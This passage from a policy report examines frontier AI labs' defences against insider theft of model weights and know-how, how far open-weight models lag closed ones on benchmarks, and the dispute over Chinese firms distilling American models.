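Background checks, the only one of these proposals that deals solely with employees, ranked last on the second list and did not appear on the first. The experts were ranking measures for the whole field of AI security, so this does not show that they thought insiders harmless. Deterrence, information sharing and confidential computing would all help against insiders recruited by a state. A resource hub ranked first for cost-effectiveness because it would be cheap to build, although it would not stop a determined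 thief.

The group had only 14 people, so one or two different participants could have changed the order. The researchers also disclose a conflict of interest. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells test attacks and security audits to AI developers, and Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Test attacks and audits are both on the lists. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for this kind of bias. The disclosure does not link background checks to Irregular's business.

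*AI Security Priorities* argues that ordinary commercial background checks, which cover criminal records and past jobs, cannot show whether someone is open to blackmail or in touch with a foreign intelligence service. A government clearance investigation looks at debts, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, patterns of mental health treatment and social media, and may include a polygraph. Lying during the investigation can have legal consequences beyond losing the job. The government could extend clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or run only selected checks, such as one for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance.

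The section supports its case with two examples, Ding and North Korean workers hired under stolen identities. The North Korean example is a good one, since a thorough identity check should expose an impostor. The Ding example is weaker because Google hired him in 2019, more than a year before he began talking to a recruiter in China, so a check at hiring would not have found that contact. Repeated checks, which the section also recommends, might have done better, but they rely partly on honest answers, and Ding had already hidden his outside work from Google.

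In a memorandum in early June 2026, the president told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed personnel vetting among the kinds of help to offer them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

### What developers promise and what they do

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave developers a good deal of freedom. They require developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models, but Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. They recommend that companies confidentially tell regulators how many people have each kind of access, including access to the weights, because publishing the details could help a thief. Confidential reporting is sensible, but it leaves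 outsiders to judge companies' security measures mostly from announcements and leaks.

Anthropic has published more about its security measures than most AI companies. In spring 2025 it announced several clearance levels for staff, permissions tied to each role, and sweeps of its offices for hidden devices, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. In May 2025 it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In a February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic conceded that "sophisticated insiders" remained out of scope because stopping them would take investments beyond what it had achieved.

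That concession matters because the insiders Anthropic left out include the recruits a foreign government would send. Anthropic's published commitments correspond roughly to RAND's level 3, although the company uses its own scale.

OpenAI's reported practice has varied by project. In July 2025, City A.M.'s *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* described fingerprint scanners and "information tenting", under which only people formally admitted to a project could discuss it. Teams developed some models on offline machines. OpenAI also had the shared repository, so a researcher could be shut out of one project's meetings and still read the code of several others.

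Reuters reports that in August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a company-wide effort that involved more than 250 people and covered over 100 service areas. Three of Reuters's sources said staff had often changed internal testing tools without a security review. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly.

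On 3 November OpenAI announced another such effort with Cathedral, the start-up that had broken into Anthropic the month before. It also raised its rewards for reporting security flaws to as much as $172,000, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. None of these efforts shows how hard it now is for an employee to take model weights or know-how.

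### Which measures anyone has tested

| Measure | Published evidence beyond expert judgement |
|---|---|
| Fewer people with access to weights | None from AI companies |
| Approval by two people | None from AI companies |
| Separate repositories | Outsiders reached OpenAI's shared repository; nobody has published a comparison with divided ones |
| Limits on outgoing data | Arithmetic gives a firm bound; research on compression; no developer's results |
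| Encrypted computing | Known gaps in current chips; no results from a developer |
| Monitoring | Missed Ding's main uploads at Google; caught Li's alleged copying, according to xAI |
| Vetting | Long use by governments; none from AI companies |
| Exit checks | Verizon reports that they have caught many breaches, without a success rate |

Limits on outgoing data have the best support because they depend on the size of the weight file rather than on anyone's honesty or attention. The evidence on monitoring and exit checks comes from only a few real cases, and nobody knows how many thefts these checks missed. Support for the other measures comes mainly from reasoning and from experience in government, where staff accept conditions that a technology company might struggle to impose.

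The break-ins by Hacktron and Cathedral are the closest thing to public test results. Both started from outside, so they tested the outer defences, which an insider would already be past. Those defences failed within three days.

A better test would give a trusted person an ordinary researcher's access and ask them to try to steal a dummy file. Delaney and colleagues want companies to test insider scenarios, including some in which a foreign intelligence service helps the insider, and to give regulators the results. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that government agencies run test attacks, because they know methods that private testers do not. No developer is known to have published the results of an insider test.

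Expert agreement offers some guidance where evidence is missing. Experts who advised RAND largely agreed on the first two security levels for know-how, on dividing up information and on the importance of personnel security. They disagreed about advanced physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. People from intelligence agencies mostly thought these essential, while some from commercial cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Each group may be generalising from the attackers it has dealt with.

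### What internal secrecy costs

Secrecy slows research, and the burden rises steeply at the upper levels. For know-how, level 5 could mean no remote work, on-site living quarters and travel restrictions. It would also prevent any one researcher from combining ideas from two of the most sensitive projects, which is often how progress happens. Keeping each set of weights in a single building could rule out training one model across several data centres. City A.M. reported that even OpenAI's project tents had frustrated some teams and slowed their collaboration.

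The experts who advised RAND did not really dispute these drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether protecting the secrets justified them. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. If only one company adopted strict controls, it would bear the entire slowdown, while much of the benefit would go to the country. This is a reason for governments to pay for some of the controls, or to require them of every developer at once.

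Open debate also suffers when researchers cannot see a neighbouring team's results, because they cannot point out its mistakes, including mistakes about safety. AI research grew out of universities, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas.

Employees may come under suspicion because of where they were born. People were already concerned about growing xenophobia in the industry when Google and OpenAI tightened their screening in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. Some Trump administration officials have since called the employment of Chinese nationals at technology companies a national security weakness. Before the June 2026 licence requirement briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign staff, officials had considered barring foreign employees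 at American developers from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, so a broad ban could deprive American companies of more know-how than it protected. Homeland Security News Wire argues instead for published, risk-based rules on sensitive access, which would at least let foreign employees know what they had to show.

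Measures that catch thieves can also catch whistleblowers, because an employee who copies documents to show a regulator that a model is dangerous looks the same in the logs as one who copies them for a competitor. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reviews of what staff publish, social media rules and a duty to report relationships. Their level 2 includes whistleblower protection, but a company would have to make sure its investigators respected it. Outsiders may be unable to tell enforcement from retaliation, as with OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

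Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that holding AI companies to account depends partly on staff who object loudly and sometimes speak in public. Security also depends on such people. According to Reuters's sources, OpenAI employees raised worries about lax controls with top executives and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. The public learned about the shared repository because five people talked to a reporter.

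## How long a lead secrecy can protect: benchmark measurements

Even perfect security would protect a developer's lead only until someone else built an equally good model without stealing anything. Open-weight models are the best public indicator of how long that takes, because anyone can download and test them. By most 2026 estimates, the best open-weight models are three to eight months behind the best closed models sold to the public.

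### The estimates

The shortest of the main estimates is also the newest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored at least as high 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind closed models.

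A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, so the figures show no clear trend.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI looked at hacking ability alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months across all abilities.

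The longest estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when the two are equal. CAISI fits these values to all the results, then converts the abilities to a points scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time.

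CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the lag in hacking ability was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed.

| Evaluator | Date | Open-weight model | Overall lag | Lag in hacking |
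|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best models since January | 4 months | |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | |

### Why they differ

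The measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). CAISI calculated that DeepSeek's published scores would imply a gap of only about two months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90 per cent to GPT-5.5's 96. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test written by CAISI, it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78.

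*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune models for public tests and public questions can end up in training data by accident. However, outsiders can't check private tests. CAISI, a government agency, chose its tests before it saw the results, which gives some protection against selecting tests that favor American companies.

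Evaluators disagree on whether the lag is longer in hacking than in other areas. Epoch AI's figures suggest it is, while CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite. They tested different models at different times, so both could be right.

Percentage gaps in benchmark scores are a poor substitute for a lead measured in months, because they vary with the index used. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3 per cent behind the best US ones, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure came from one leaderboard, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 65 on another index, a gap of 28 per cent. Artificial Analysis publishes both that index and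 the one Raschka used, on which the same two models are 8 per cent apart.

### What the scores leave out

Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which could change his figures considerably. Ergo's 177-day lag is counted from the public release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model of the same class, 63 days before that, and its staff had been using it for 42 days before the announcement. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5, Ergo was 282 days behind what Anthropic had internally.

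The lead that developers hold in unreleased models matters most for theft. Someone who stole the weights of a model already on sale would gain a few months over waiting for an open-weight equivalent. If the model were unreleased, the thief would also gain however long the developer had kept it back.

Benchmark scores can also make trailing developers look closer to the leaders than they are. The AI blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, treats an open-weight model's benchmark results as an upper limit on its quality, because almost everything except speed and price tends to be worse in practice. Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 fit that view. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best publicly released closed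 models completed it in six or seven. The simulated network had no defenders, so these figures probably overstate what any of the models could do against a well-run company.

For an attacker, though, the practical gap may be smaller than the measured one. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, which a paying customer cannot do, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Price also matters. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals in which a restricted OpenAI model met 81 per cent of its hacking objectives and a DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model, so a criminal could try several times with DeepSeek for the price of one attempt with OpenAI's model.

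### Catching up without theft

Publication is the easiest way for other developers to catch up. Papers and published weights give every developer the same starting point, and even a product announcement shows that a capability is possible.

Independent discovery can be quick once people know what to look for. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept both the training method and the model's raw reasoning secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, 130 days later by Raschka's count, and published its method. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained some of those outputs. Other teams soon reproduced parts of the published method on small models, so the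 idea was not hard to use once it was explained.

Companies can gain know-how by hiring people, without anyone copying a file. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. A developer in Beijing can therefore recruit many capable people who have never worked for an American company and so bring no secrets from one.

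### The dispute over distillation

A developer distils a closed model by training its own model on the closed model's answers to questions chosen to draw out a particular skill, such as fixing faulty code. The method works best if the answers include the reasoning behind them. In 2025, DeepSeek greatly improved the mathematics and coding of smaller open-weight models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by its R1 model.

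In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it described resellers who spread requests over many accounts so that closing one made little difference. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day.

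In an advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, repeated the charge about proxy networks and fraudulent accounts and called the results "stolen intelligence".

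That phrase overstates the legal position, because distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers commonly use it on their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models, so a company that does this breaches its contract, and one that opens accounts under false names may also commit fraud. Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Several leading Chinese developers also deny that it explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware.

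Reuters found disagreement about how much distillation had narrowed the gap. An unnamed American official said Washington saw it as the main reason, whereas two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. Bloomberg Intelligence credited growing expertise and skill at getting more out of Chinese chips.

Anthropic's numbers can support either side. If an average answer ran to 1,000 words, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have yielded about 13 billion words, a tiny share of the trillions used in a model's main training. But companies use distilled answers mostly in the later stages, where much less data can make a large difference, and 13 million is many times the number of examples DeepSeek needed in 2025. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look too few to account for a whole frontier model, though Anthropic may have detected only part of the total. A company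 that distils still needs a strong model of its own to start from and the chips to train it.

Changes in the gap as distillation gets harder could show more clearly how long a lead secrecy can protect. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and American developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the gap might widen to nine months. But the United States was also cutting off Chinese companies' access to rented chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases for lack of them. If the gap grows, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

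### Whether a few months are worth protecting

If competitors will have an equivalent model by summer, strict licensing and internal secrecy may do more harm than good. Uren (2026) made a version of this argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* on 26 June, while the US government was still restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Restrictions can also help competitors. Some experts told Geo News that the restrictions on Anthropic had increased worldwide demand for GLM-5.2.

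Uren was right about the direction but probably too early. A few weeks later, the British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. It never produced an attack that took full control, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. According to the House committees' report, however, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. That was five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

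What defenders did with the five months is therefore a good test of whether the lead mattered. A paper summarised by Mediafax compared 13 companies that had early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology firms that could not get it. The 13 companies each disclosed roughly 36 more flaws per month than expected, on a base of 29. Over five months, that would be more than 2,300 extra flaws. When the comparison group is 26 large companies from outside China, the gain falls from about 120 per cent to 40 per cent, which would be nearer 750 extra flaws. Even the lower figure is substantial, although Anthropic chose which companies got early access and the disclosed flaws may not all have been fixed.

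Fixes also have to reach users. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet shipped, and the model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A lead of several months is long enough to repair and update a browser. It is much less useful to a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years, or against a danger such as biological weapons, where the defence might be a vaccine that takes years to develop.

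A lead could also give its holder time to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that American companies can pause for safety only for as long as their lead over China lasts, so he wants that lead to be as large as possible. Anthropic would benefit commercially from tighter limits on its competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, extra months will go into staying ahead rather than into safety. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, reasoned this way when he put the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts".

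### Why the gap does not measure the effect of controls

None of these figures measures how much secrecy or licensing lengthens the lead, since nobody can observe the same companies without them. The US government never enforced its 2025 licence requirement for model weights, which exempted open-weight models, so researchers cannot compare the lead before and after enforcement. Developers kept their weights secret throughout for commercial reasons.

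The gap has obvious causes besides secrecy, such as computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the United States has received about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 per cent. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage higher, at about 16 to one. With that much more hardware, American companies would probably lead even if they published everything. A small gap would not show that secrecy has failed, because the gap might have been even smaller without it. If recruited employees have been passing secrets to competitors, the measured gap already reflects that theft.

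Open-weight models also show only part of what competitors can do. Some companies keep their best models closed, and a government programme might never publish anything. Other companies publish late. For example, Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work.

Researchers could better estimate the effect of secrecy by comparing how long competitors took to adopt techniques that leading developers published with how long they took to adopt similar techniques that were concealed. DeepSeek took at most 130 days to match the concealed method behind o1-preview, but a single case with a disputed history cannot show how long it would have taken if OpenAI had published the method.
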